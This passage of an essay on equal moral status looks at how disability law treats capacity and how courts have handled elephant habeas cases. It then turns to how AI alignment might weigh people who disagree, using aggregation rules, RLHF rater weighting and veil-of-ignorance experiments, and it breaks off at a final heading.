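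Under the old test, a woman with an intellectual disability would have had to show that she resembled people without one. Since *Andrews*, she can admit the difference and show that a law disadvantages her because of it. Judges still need a standard for deciding which characteristics resemble race and which disadvantages count, as Westen would have predicted. But that standard depends mainly on what laws do to people, and only indirectly on how well people can think.

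American judges kept the older language of likeness. In the US Supreme Court's *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), Justice White described equal protection as essentially a direction to treat similarly situated people alike. A Texas city required a special permit for homes for people with intellectual disabilities and had refused one to an organisation that wanted to open such a home. American courts apply very strict scrutiny to laws that classify people by race and fairly strict scrutiny to laws that classify them by sex. For most other laws, they ask only whether the classification is rationally connected to a legitimate purpose.

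A lower court had applied intermediate scrutiny. White's majority refused to do so, partly because people with intellectual disabilities are "different, immutably so, in relevant respects". Legislatures have to consider those differences when they provide special schooling, for example, and White thought stricter review might discourage legislatures from helping.

The city still lost. Its officials cited the neighbours' fears, a nearby school and the risk of floods, but they would have allowed an apartment building, a nursing home or a fraternity on the same site without the special permit. Disability Justice's *City of Cleburne* (2026) reports that the court concluded the permit requirement appeared to rest on an "irrational prejudice". The residents' mental abilities differed from other people's, but the city had not shown that this difference would cause more problems for the neighbours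 than a fraternity would.

Justice Marshall agreed with the result but wanted stricter review. He remarked that a "men only" sign looks very different on a courthouse door than on a bathroom door. A real difference between people can matter for one purpose and not for another. Marshall thought the long history of segregating disabled people gave judges a reason to look closely each time. The majority's test lets a legislature rely on someone's low capacity whenever it has a rational reason. Bornstein, in *Contextualizing Cleburne*, reported that most legal experts criticised the opinion as aberrant and unsound.

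### Legal capacity for everyone

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, goes further than either court. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. Legal capacity includes both the standing to hold rights, such as the right to own a house, and the power to exercise them, such as by selling it. Guardianship laws have traditionally let people keep their rights but given someone else the power to exercise them.

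The UN committee that monitors the Convention explained Article 12 in its *General Comment No. 1* (2014). It distinguished legal capacity, which belongs to everyone, from mental capacity, which varies between people and situations. A state may not take away someone's legal capacity because their mental capacity is low. The state must also replace substituted decisions, which someone else makes in a person's supposed best interests, with supported decisions, which the person makes with help. For example, a friend might explain a tenancy agreement in simple words, or a bank might accept instructions by gesture.

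This is probably the clearest attempt in law to make equal status independent of ability. The Committee treated differences in decision-making ability as a reason to give people more help, and denied that they ever justify giving people less power.

English law takes the approach that the Committee rejected. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, officials must assume that an adult can make a decision until someone shows otherwise. They must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they may not infer incapacity from an unwise choice. But if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves a person unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision, somebody else may decide in that person's best interests. This *functional test* applies to one decision at a time, so a man may be unable to decide whether to sell his house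 but able to choose where to have lunch.

The Committee criticised states for applying functional tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way. Suppose the brother and a neighbour with early dementia weigh up the same bad loan equally badly. The brother is allowed to sign because his confusion has no medical cause, while the neighbour could lose the power to sign. Parliament could remove this difference by testing everyone who wants to borrow money, but few people would welcome that, and the brother would probably fail.

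The Committee also objected that those who apply such a test presume they can accurately assess the inner workings of the mind, and then deny a basic right to anyone who fails. This resembles both Carter's objection to looking inside people and the argument about error rates. But the argument about error rates is weaker here than it was for votes, because officials assess only selected people and because wrongly trusting someone's judgement can do serious harm, as when a confused patient refuses insulin.

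### When nobody can tell what a person wants

On the Committee's view, a woman in a coma has legal capacity even though she cannot tell the surgeons whether to operate. The Committee says that when serious efforts to discover a person's wishes have failed, others should act on the *best interpretation* of that person's will and preferences, instead of on their best interests. If the woman was a Jehovah's Witness who had always refused blood transfusions, her past refusals would matter more than a doctor's opinion of what was good for her.

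Critics reply that somebody else still makes the decision, whatever lawyers call it. They are right, but it matters which standard that person uses, since the woman's religion and her health may call for different decisions. The standard is less helpful for someone like Sesha, who has never been able to state a view about surgery. Her family can see what she enjoys and what frightens her, but the best interpretation of those signs may be hard to distinguish from a judgement about what is good for her.

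Severe dementia raises a different problem, because the person may once have had a clear will and now have different preferences. A lifelong vegetarian, for example, may start asking for sausages. Someone has to choose between his earlier convictions and what he wants today, and that choice is no easier when it is described as support.

The most serious objection is about protection from harm. In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the case of a severely mentally ill woman who refused treatment for breast cancer. German law then allowed doctors to treat such a patient against her will only in closed confinement, and there was no reason to confine her because she was too weak to walk away. The court held that this gap in the law violated the state's duty to protect people who cannot form a free will. It did not think the Committee had satisfactorily answered the question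 of what the state should do for such people.

The Committee can point out that states may protect people with rules that apply to everyone, such as rules against fraud and undue influence. Those rules would help a man whose carer is emptying his bank account, but they would do little for the woman with cancer, because nobody was manipulating her.

Many states have not accepted the Committee's reading, which is authoritative but not binding. When Canada ratified the Convention in 2010, it reserved the right to keep substituted decisions in appropriate circumstances, with safeguards. Australia declared that it understands the Convention to allow them as a last resort. Some countries have moved towards the Committee's position. Peru largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2018, and Colombia did so in 2019. Peru's reform still kept a form of restricted capacity for people in a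 coma who had not already chosen someone to support them.

The objections show that the power to make decisions must in practice depend partly on capacity, because a few people can't exercise it even with help. They do not show that these people have a lower status. A state can let someone else choose the unconscious woman's treatment and still owe her the same concern it owes any other patient.

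### Is liberty the same for everyone?

The UK Supreme Court's *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council* (2014) concerned two sisters, MIG and MEG, and an unrelated man, P. All three lacked the mental capacity to decide where to live. MIG was devoted to her foster mother and never tried to leave the house alone, but would have been stopped if she had. MEG lived in a small residential home, where staff sometimes restrained her. P, who had cerebral palsy and Down's syndrome, lived in a staffed bungalow and often went out with a helper. If these arrangements deprived them of their liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the state needed formal authorisation and regular independent checks.

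The Court of Appeal had decided against P after comparing him with another person of the same age and disabilities. The Supreme Court of Canada had rejected this kind of comparison in *Andrews*. Under it, the more closely disabled people as a group were supervised, the less any one of them could complain. The UK Supreme Court compared P with everyone else. Lady Hale, who gave the main judgment, held that what would deprive a non-disabled person of liberty also deprives a disabled person of it. The test was whether someone was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. The court found that all three had lost their liberty, though three of the seven judges disagreed about the sisters.

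Lady Hale thought that whether someone was comfortable or did not object was irrelevant to whether they had been deprived of their liberty. "A gilded cage is still a cage," she wrote (quoted in Souresh and Cairns, 2026, *A new era for detention in care*). According to The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, her reasoning rests on the same philosophy as the disability convention. The dissenters replied that nobody using ordinary language would say that people living happily in a family home were deprived of their liberty.

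The *Cheshire West* ruling brought many more people under the safeguards. Care providers made 13,700 referrals for authorisation in the year before the ruling. In 2023/24 there were 332,455 in England alone, about 24 times as many, and a backlog of 123,790 cases. In 2025 the Court of Appeal still followed *Cheshire West* when it held that a local authority with parental responsibility could not consent to a child's detention.

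Northern Ireland's health minister then proposed a code of practice under which people who lacked mental capacity could consent to their care arrangements by showing that they were content with them. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the UK Supreme Court whether the code would be lawful. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven judges unanimously approved the proposal and overruled *Cheshire West*. They held that supervision and control are not enough to establish a deprivation of liberty. Courts must also consider the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, their purpose, and how normal the setting is. In a difficult case they can ask how close the arrangement comes to confinement in a prison cell.

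Lord Sales and Lady Simler, who wrote the judgment, denied that this gave disabled people a weaker right. In *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) quote their statement that "liberty means the same thing for everyone", which is the physical freedom to go where one pleases. A person who is unconscious, or too profoundly disabled to conceive of leaving, has no such freedom to lose. The judges approved an earlier decision about a 12-year-old girl who responded to the world like a baby of a few months. Her carers supervised her constantly because she needed care, and she could neither leave nor form a wish to. On this reasoning, the law does not discriminate against her by treating her differently from a non-disabled girl who is locked in, because the two are not in a "materially similar position".

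The majority in 2014 and the whole court in 2026 both held that liberty is the same for everyone, but they reached opposite conclusions about MIG and MEG. The 2014 majority looked at what carers would stop a person from doing, while the 2026 court also looked at what the person was able to do and how she felt about her situation. Westen's point applies here because the shared principle could not determine which comparison was right.

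For people who have some awareness of their surroundings, the judges lowered the level of ability needed for valid consent. Someone who fails the functional test may still give valid consent if she has a basic understanding of how she lives and can show whether she is happy with it. Courts should not infer consent where there is serious doubt, and compliance may count for little if sedatives could explain it. The judges thought MIG and MEG had been content enough to consent, and left open whether P had lost his liberty.

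In one respect this ruling is closer to Article 12 than the 2014 decision was, because the wishes of people who lack mental capacity now carry legal weight. Hall (2026), in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, highlighted the judges' view that respecting such wishes is part of respecting a person's dignity. But MIG's consent means that she loses the safeguards. Three charities that intervened in the case condemned the ruling. The National Autistic Society's *‘The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation’* (2026) warned that it could remove basic protections from hundreds of thousands of disabled people.

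The judges anticipated this objection. They said that wanting independent checks is a bad reason to stretch the meaning of detention, and that people in care have other protections, including external reviews. This is a fair point about Article 5. Parliament could require independent visits for everyone under constant supervision without classifying them all as detained. Meanwhile, some of the people least able to complain about their care have lost their Article 5 right to a speedy court review.

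The new test is also harder to apply. The judges acknowledged, in passages reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, that it can be difficult to tell whether a disabled person agrees or objects to restrictive care. Some people communicate only by sounds or gestures, for instance. Mark Stephens, a human rights lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*, accepted that the judgment may be legally correct but feared that overstretched care services would apply it inconsistently. Two social workers were more likely to reach the same answer under the old test, though it was crude.

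### Elephants, infants and companies

In *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court ruled by five votes to two that an elephant could not use habeas corpus, a writ that makes a jailer justify a detention, to challenge her confinement. The elephant, Happy, had lived at the Bronx Zoo since the 1970s, and researchers had found that she could recognise herself in a mirror. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, applied for the writ on her behalf. Chief Judge DiFiore held that the writ protects the liberty of human beings and that Happy, however intelligent, was not a person in the relevant sense. DiFiore also feared that a ruling for Happy would disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership.

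DiFiore added that animals can't bear legal duties. Newborn babies can't either, but a court will still order a stranger who has taken a baby to give it back. In a 2014 case about a chimpanzee, a New York court had tried to answer this objection by saying that human beings *collectively* have the ability to bear responsibilities. The majority in Happy's case drew a similar contrast between species. This argument, that a being should have the status of its kind, is still open to McMahan's question of why other people's abilities should give rights to a baby who will never acquire them.

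The argument also rests on a mistake about how rights and duties usually go together. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in the early twentieth century that one person's claim corresponds to a duty on somebody else. A baby's right not to be hit consists in other people's duty not to hit her, so she can have it without having any duties herself. The idea that rights are given in exchange for duties is more plausible for contracts, where each side normally gains rights by taking on obligations. An elephant could not do that, but Happy's lawyers were not asking for her to have the right to make contracts.

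Judge Wilson, dissenting, recalled that courts had used habeas corpus to help enslaved people, wives and children when the law denied them many of the rights of free men. He thought the court should consider whether Happy's confinement was unjust, not whether she was already a legal person. Judge Rivera argued that if human beings without full legal rights and responsibilities may use habeas corpus, so may any other autonomous being.

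Rivera's argument treats one capacity, autonomy, as sufficient for protection but not necessary, so human beings who lack it would lose nothing. But her argument would not help a creature less impressive than an elephant, which, as Singer would point out, could suffer just as badly in a cage.

In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar petition for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. It held that the state's habeas corpus statute applies only to persons, and that no degree of cognitive or social sophistication makes an elephant a person. The reasoning is simpler than in the New York decision because it relies on the meaning of the statute and not on duties. It explains why the judges could not release the elephants, but not why a legislature should exclude them.

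Legislatures have drawn the line for legal personhood elsewhere for other purposes. A company can own land, sue and pay fines, though it has no feelings. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with human representatives to act for it. Lawmakers can evidently give legal personhood to anything when doing so is useful. A company can at least bear duties, but only because directors and employees act for it, and people could act for an elephant too.

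Companies therefore show that neither consciousness nor reasoning is necessary for legal standing, but this does not settle who deserves equal concern. Nobody thinks that shareholders who dissolve a company have killed someone. A company's rights serve the people who own it, work for it and trade with it, whereas a baby's right not to be hit serves the baby. A judge who refuses to hear an elephant's case because the elephant is not a legal person has not decided whether the law should protect the elephant for her own sake.

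### Can legal practice count as a justification?

The cases and statutes give capacity very different roles:

| Legal question | Does the answer depend on the person's capacities? |
|---|---|
| Is it an offence to hit this person? | No |
| May this adult citizen vote in a UK election? | There is no test of mental capacity |
| Is this person responsible for a crime? | Yes, partly |
| May this person refuse an operation in England? | Yes, for each decision |
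| May a state remove legal capacity under Article 12? | No, on the Committee's reading |
| Has a carer in the UK deprived this person of liberty? | Partly, since 2026 |
| Can this elephant use habeas corpus in Colorado? | No, because she is not human |

Capacity matters most when people exercise a power or answer for what they did, and much less when the law protects them from others. Voting is an exception, even though it is a power that affects other people. In 2006 the UK Parliament abolished the common-law rule that a person's mental state could make them legally incapable of voting. The functional test doesn't apply to voting either, and nobody may vote on another adult's behalf by claiming to act in that adult's best interests. The brother therefore needs no particular level of reasoning to keep his vote, though a severe enough impairment could take away his power to sell his house.

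A defender of equality might treat this practice as evidence. Judges have long protected people like Sesha from assault without first settling the basis of their moral status, and any theory that implied they had less protection would conflict with a conviction most people hold firmly. Philosophers often test principles against such convictions. Courts also provide equal protection every day without a factual test, which answers the worry that it is unworkable without one.

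But a long-standing practice can be wrong, like the Texas law that excluded Sweatt. Someone who doubts equality could say that judges protect everyone alike out of habit, or for administrative reasons that would apply even if people were unequal. Answering this doubt requires reasons from outside the practice for thinking it is good. The Universal Declaration doesn't supply those reasons either, because its delegates agreed on equal rights without agreeing on why people should have them.

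Practice is also a poor guide where lawyers disagree. The Committee and the governments that made reservations read Article 12 differently, and each can cite laws that support its reading. In May 2026 a lawyer could have cited *Cheshire West* to show that contentment does not affect whether a disabled person has lost her liberty. By the evening of 2 June, lawyers could no longer cite the case for this, although MIG's life with her foster mother had not changed since the judges first considered it.

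## How can an AI system give equal weight to people who disagree?

A judge applies laws that an elected legislature can change, but a company that trains an AI chatbot has to settle some of the same moral questions without a legislature. Suppose the engineer and her brother both ask the chatbot whether a doctor may help their dying father end his life. She thinks the decision is their father's alone, and her brother thinks nobody may take an innocent life. The same system has to answer both of them, along with millions of other users who hold one view or the other.

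The company could let the chatbot adopt the values of whoever is using it. That is harmless when someone wants holiday advice, but the father also has an interest in this conversation, and he isn't using the chatbot. Any limit on how far the system follows its users has to come from some other principle. Someone has to choose that principle, and this choice is the moral side of *value alignment*, the work of making an AI system act on values or principles that people have good reason to accept.

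Treating users alike doesn't settle who should choose the system's principles. A company might give every customer the same service while its own staff write them. Or it might poll the public and then train the system to serve a majority that cares nothing for the minority.

### Why not use the correct moral theory?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles when people will go on disagreeing, rather than try to find out what is right and train the system to do it. Gabriel gave two reasons. First, no existing theory is likely to contain the whole truth about morality, since each of the main Western candidates either has strongly counterintuitive implications or leaves too much open. Second, even someone who had found the truth could not persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, a situation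 Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Training a powerful system on one moral doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reasonably reject it.

If the system learned from human behaviour, developers would still have to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and Gabriel added that people's actual conduct may be wrong. The usual training methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely, and constitutional AI, in which the model revises its answers to fit a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) pointed out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that either method can instil principles chosen by experts or by the public, so neither settles who ought to choose them.

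Gabriel's argument rests mainly on his second reason, which depends on a view about equality. A doctor who knows that a drug is poisonous doesn't need her patients to agree before she refuses to prescribe it. Likewise, someone convinced that she knows the moral truth could ask why other people's disagreement should stop her from acting on it. Gabriel replied that the political theories he draws on "start from the conviction that people are free and equal". If people are free and equal, the engineer's better reasoning gives her no right to choose the chatbot's principles for her brother. This resembles what Kirby called equal authority. Gabriel openly assumed this equality and did not try to prove it, because he wanted principles that people could accept for different religious and philosophical reasons.

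Steingrüber and Baum gave a different reason why the public should choose. They thought that certainty about the right principles would justify imposing them, but reasonable people disagree so widely that nobody has that certainty. Public participation is supposed to supply the missing justification. This argument relies less on equality than Gabriel's does, but it is also weaker. Without certainty, no expert can claim authority by pointing to a proof, but some people could still be more likely than others to be right, so uncertainty doesn't show that everyone should have an equal say.

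A theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet might seem to fill this gap. Suppose voters judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time. A majority of three voters is then right about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum noted that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, that the theorem also applies to a panel of experts, and that it assumes there is a correct answer.

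The theorem also doesn't favour equal votes when some voters are known to be better judges. If one member of a panel is right 90 percent of the time and the other two 60 percent, their majority is right 79 percent of the time, so the panel would do better to let its best member decide. Supporters of double votes for graduates could use the same calculation. A defender of equal votes therefore needs either a reason that isn't about accuracy or a reason to distrust whoever identifies the best judges.

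Steingrüber and Baum thought the most promising argument of the first kind was that experts who choose a system's principles would illegitimately coerce its users. This argument succeeds only if AI training can coerce people, the coercion is illegitimate, public participation would make it legitimate, and expert choice could not. The first condition is doubtful for a chatbot that people can stop using, but much more plausible for a system that decides whether they get a loan or a benefit.

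### Human rights, votes and vetoes

Gabriel examined three ways of choosing principles fairly. One is to look for principles that most people already accept. Human rights are the obvious candidate because people from different traditions support them for different reasons. But rights not to be harmed, which have the widest support, rule out only some actions, and a chatbot could not use them to decide how to advise the siblings. Rights to food or health care give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them.

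Gabriel also considered the many published codes of AI ethics. A 2019 survey of 84 documents found that they converged on transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but differed about what these principles meant and to whom they applied. Companies had written more of the documents than any other kind of author. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented, so the convergence does not show that people who were not consulted there agree with the principles.

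Voting is another of Gabriel's procedures. He noted that one person, one vote can express equality, and that a vote can give principles a legitimacy that good arguments alone do not. However, he left open whether individuals or states should be represented. If a country of 1 million people and a country of 100 million each cast one vote on a global system's principles, each resident of the smaller country has 100 times the weight of a resident of the larger. Both countries could say that the vote treated them as equals. (His remaining procedure, the veil of ignorance, has since been the subject of experiments.)

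In a 2022 essay, Gabriel argued that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI systems that help shape a society's basic institutions. On this view, such systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. This explains why a system that allocates benefits should meet a stricter standard than one that recommends films. The argument extends equality from the state to machines that do some of its work, but it does not change the case for equality among citizens.

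Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, developed the idea into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They criticised two popular aims for AI systems, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, for giving too little guidance when a system affects several people in different settings. Being helpful to a landlord, for instance, may mean being unhelpful to his tenant. They also thought the usual justification for these aims was of the wrong kind, because it ignores the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They proposed that developers align systems with principles that result from fair processes.

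The tenant's claim to a justification does not depend on how well she reasons, so this approach appeals to anyone who wants equality without a test of ability. But the approach assumes that the landlord owes her a justification. An aristocrat who thought he owed reasons only to other aristocrats would reject that assumption, and Gabriel and Keeling do not address their argument to him.

Treating claims fairly can also mean treating them unequally. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* follows the philosopher John Broome in holding that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two people have claims of strength 3 and 1 to a single hospital bed. A lottery that gave them chances of 75 and 25 percent would respect both claims in proportion, while a coin toss would ignore the difference in strength. The hospital would still treat the two people as equals in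 one sense, because it measures both claims by the same standard, much as Singer's principle gives each unit of interest the same weight.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, opposed the common practice of adding up people's preferences and training a system to satisfy the total. Stated preferences may be a poor guide to people's welfare or to what is acceptable, and a single total doesn't suit people's diverse interests or the many uses of AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed aligning each system with norms that fit its social role and that everyone with a stake in it would negotiate and agree on. For example, an AI tutor should perhaps withhold an answer until the pupil has tried the problem, while an AI court interpreter should translate everything that is said.

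Requiring everyone to agree would give each person a veto, which is a strong form of equality. But agreements also reflect bargaining power, a problem Hobbes's argument shares. A software company that can easily find other customers needs a single clerk's agreement much less than the clerk needs access to the software. An agreement is fair only if the parties negotiate on roughly equal terms, so this proposal also has to assume equality before the talks begin. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that aggregation overlooks the individuality of persons. This is a good reason not to merge everyone's preferences into one, but it doesn't establish how much each individual should count.

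Real negotiations among millions of people are impractical. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a proposal by Levine and colleagues that an AI system instead model the objections of the people it affects before acting. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas also thought that a justification should address the people affected, but he wanted an actual discussion with them. The difference matters for equality because a model may predict the objections of people who write a lot online better than those of people who write little. The paper also reports that current simulations do not meet standards of deliberation and representation on contested moral questions.

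### Three ways of counting everyone once

Even if everyone has an equal say, someone must still choose an *aggregation rule*, which turns many people's preferences or claims into one decision. Suppose an AI system's decisions will affect 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, and its developers can train it to follow one of three policies. The numbers are units of benefit each person would receive.

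| Policy | Each of 60 people in A | Each of 40 people in B | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 10 | 1 | 640 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 600 | 6 |
| Z | 8 | 5 | 680 | 5 |

If everyone votes for the policy that benefits them most, X wins by 60 votes to 40. A rule that maximizes total benefit picks Z, and one that maximizes the benefit to the worst-off person picks Y.

All three rules count each person once. If a member of A and a member of B exchanged names, the outcome under each rule would stay the same. Social choice theorists call this property *anonymity*, and it is the most natural way to formalize giving people equal weight. It rules out counting graduates twice or giving one race's votes more weight than another's. But it is not enough to decide between X, Y and Z, even though the people in B would get six times as much under Y as under X.

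One way to compare the rules is to ask how much weight a unit of benefit to someone in B would need in order for each policy to have the highest weighted total. Let a unit for someone in A count as 1 and a unit for someone in B count as *w*. Moving from X to Z costs the people in A 120 units and gives the people in B 160, so X is better only if

120 > 160*w*,

which means that *w* is less than 0.75. Moving from Z to Y costs the people in A another 120 and gives the people in B 40, so Y is better only if *w* is more than 3. Between those values, Z has the highest weighted total.

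The majority therefore picks the policy that would have the greatest total benefit only if B's interests were discounted by more than a quarter. This can happen even if no voter holds B in contempt, because a vote does not record how much the voter has at stake. Conversely, the rule that favours the worst-off has the same effect as counting each of B's units as more than three of A's. Its defenders would say that they do not value B's members more as people, and that anyone in the same position would get the same priority. That is a reasonable answer, but the rule would still pick Y if Z gave each member of A 800 units instead of 8.

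A developer who chooses Z faces another problem because the totals depend on what people report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warned that aggregation gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences. If everyone in B claims that Y is worth 9 units to them, Y's apparent total rises to 720, and choosing the highest total now means choosing Y instead of Z. Honest people would then have less influence than those who exaggerate.

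Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, concluded that choosing an aggregation rule is itself a moral decision. Asking the public instead of consulting a moral theory makes the moral question harder to see. Developers still have to decide whose views count, how to measure those views and how to combine them. Gabriel also pointed to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet all of a short list of conditions that each look reasonable.

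It also matters what developers ask people about. Baum and Slavkovik discussed a moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child in the Vietnam War and is an important historical document. Suppose three people agree that the photograph should stay only if it is historically important *and* the harm of showing it is acceptable. They judge the two questions as follows:

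| | Important? | Harm acceptable? | Should it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A system that follows the majority's answer to each question will keep the photograph, while one that follows the majority's final verdict will remove it. Both give each of the three people one vote on everything they are asked, so the designer decides the outcome by choosing which question to ask.

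### When some people supply more ratings

Developers who use RLHF often pool ratings from many people, and pooling can break even the simple rule of counting each person once. If rater *i* supplies *n*ᵢ comparisons and training gives every comparison the same weight, that rater's share of the influence is

*n*ᵢ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ),

where *k* is the number of raters. Someone who rates all day has more influence than someone who rates for an hour.

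Suppose 60 raters prefer blunt answers and supply 10 comparisons each, while 40 prefer cautious answers and supply 60 each. Most raters prefer bluntness, but 2,400 of the 3,000 comparisons, or 80 percent, favour caution. Each rater who prefers caution has six times the influence of one who prefers bluntness.

The usual model of human choice converts these comparisons into scores. It assumes, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, that the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(β*U*(*c*)), where *U* is the option's value and β measures how reliably people choose the better one. With β set at 1, a cautious answer scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than a blunt one in the pooled data. If the developer divides each rater's weight by the number of comparisons they supplied, the difference becomes ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, so the blunt answer scores higher even though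 the raters' choices are the same.

Correcting the weights gives the raters an equal say, but not the public, who never chose the raters. It also doesn't help the 40 people who prefer caution. If training pushes the system hard towards whichever answer scores higher, a 60 to 40 majority can produce blunt answers nearly every time, just as a majority vote gives group A everything it wants under X. An early response to this problem, MaxMin-RLHF (2024), learned separate scores for groups with different preferences and trained the model to do as well as possible for the group it served worst, which is the rule that picks Y. This protects minorities, but the outcome depends heavily on how developers divide people into groups, since a very small group can then determine how the system treats everybody.

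Developers influence a model before anyone rates it, when they train it on a large collection of text. Neuman (2026) observed in *Justice After Identity* that this text is not a democratic sample of human experience. Affluent, literate and well-connected people produce and preserve more documents, English is over-represented, and outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalised groups. Neuman also cautioned that passages do not all have equal influence on the model, because of repetition, filtering and later training. Developers could add more writing by under-represented people, but they would have to decide whether to weight it by population, vulnerability or past exclusion, and each option reflects a view of justice.

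For political questions, some researchers would give equal weight to sides instead of individuals. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes *maximum equal approval*. Under this standard, the same percentage of people on each side should approve of a system's answer on a controversial topic, and that percentage should be as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective. Developers can test this with a survey, and no one has to decide which side is right.

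Giving each side of a dispute equal weight can mean giving individual people unequal weight. Suppose 95 people out of 100 are on one side and 5 are on the other. One answer wins the approval of 70 percent of each side, or 70 people. Another wins 90 percent of the large side and 60 percent of the small one, or 88 to 89 people. Maximum equal approval favours the first answer. In effect, each member of the small side counts for 19 times as much as a member of the large one. That may be right for a dispute about religion, where a minority needs protection from a system that repeats the majority's views. It is less attractive if the five people believe that the earth is flat. Someone has to decide which disputes should give a minority this extra weight.

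### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls suggested that people would choose fair principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own class, race, talents or beliefs. Someone choosing between policies X, Y and Z would not know whether she was in group A or B, so she could not pick the policy that suited her. Gabriel's third procedure was to ask what principles for AI people would choose in this position. He thought they would want AI to be safe and would probably oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

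Rawls's veil of ignorance assumes that people are equals, so it does not show that they are. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes people behind the veil as knowing only the characteristics and interests relevant to their roles as free and equal moral persons. Someone who believes people have natural ranks would object that the veil hides exactly the facts that matter.

People who accept the veil can still disagree about how a person behind it would choose. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that she would have an equal chance of being anyone and would choose the option with the highest expected benefit. With 60 people in A and 40 in B, the expected benefit is 6.4 units from X, 6 from Y and 6.8 from Z, so she would choose Z. Rawls thought she would guard against the worst outcome, which means choosing Y. Harsanyi's result also depends on the equal chances. If she were told that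 she had a 90 percent chance of being in A, the expected benefit would be 9.1 units from X, 6 from Y and 7.7 from Z, so she would choose X under his rule.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested what people choose. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101 after excluding those who failed comprehension questions. In each study, participants harvested trees for a bonus in a game with three computer bots, which they were usually told were other people. The four players had fields with different densities of trees, and an AI assistant would help some of them.

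Each participant chose the principle the assistant would follow. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields, or it could collect trees for the most disadvantaged. In half of the design, participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before learning which field was theirs, while the others already knew.

The veil made participants more likely to choose the principle of helping the disadvantaged in four of the five studies. In the first, with 239 people, it multiplied the odds of choosing that principle by 9.3, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. In two larger studies of about 890 people each, it multiplied the odds by 2.6 and 2.2. If half of the participants who knew their field had chosen the principle, multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise that share to about 72 percent.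 One of the larger studies replaced the written description with a game that participants played in real time.

Participants then imagined another round in a new position, where their original principle would in some cases cost them money, and chose again. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept to that choice against their own interest, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. The veil had no such effect on people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, of whom 29 and 33 percent kept to their choice. Weidinger and colleagues took this as support for Rawls's idea that people would keep endorsing what they had chosen behind the veil.

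The researchers also asked participants to explain their choices. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent and political views for less than 3 percent. The researchers concluded that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. That may be so, but participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who had just decided to help the disadvantaged would naturally call the decision fair, whatever had prompted it.

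Two of the results fit the researchers' explanation less well. In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were bots, and those behind the veil were still more likely to help the worst-placed player. In the fifth, the researchers showed the consequences in a chart and called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that people may need words to recognise a moral question. Participants in the other studies may also have inferred from the word "disadvantaged" which answer was the decent one.

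Participants could choose between only two principles. They couldn't tell the assistant to divide its time equally, or to guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total, although earlier experiments had found support for mixed rules of that kind. In the three-policy example, guaranteeing everyone at least 5 units and then maximising the total would mean choosing Z. The participants in the first three studies all lived in the United Kingdom, and the harvesting bonus was at most £1.50. Weidinger and colleagues accepted that evidence about what people choose cannot by itself settle which procedure is right. The experiments show that ordinary people can use the veil and often favour the worst-off when they do, but they can't show that people deserve an equal chance of each position, because the researchers built that into the game.

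### Testing whether models treat people alike

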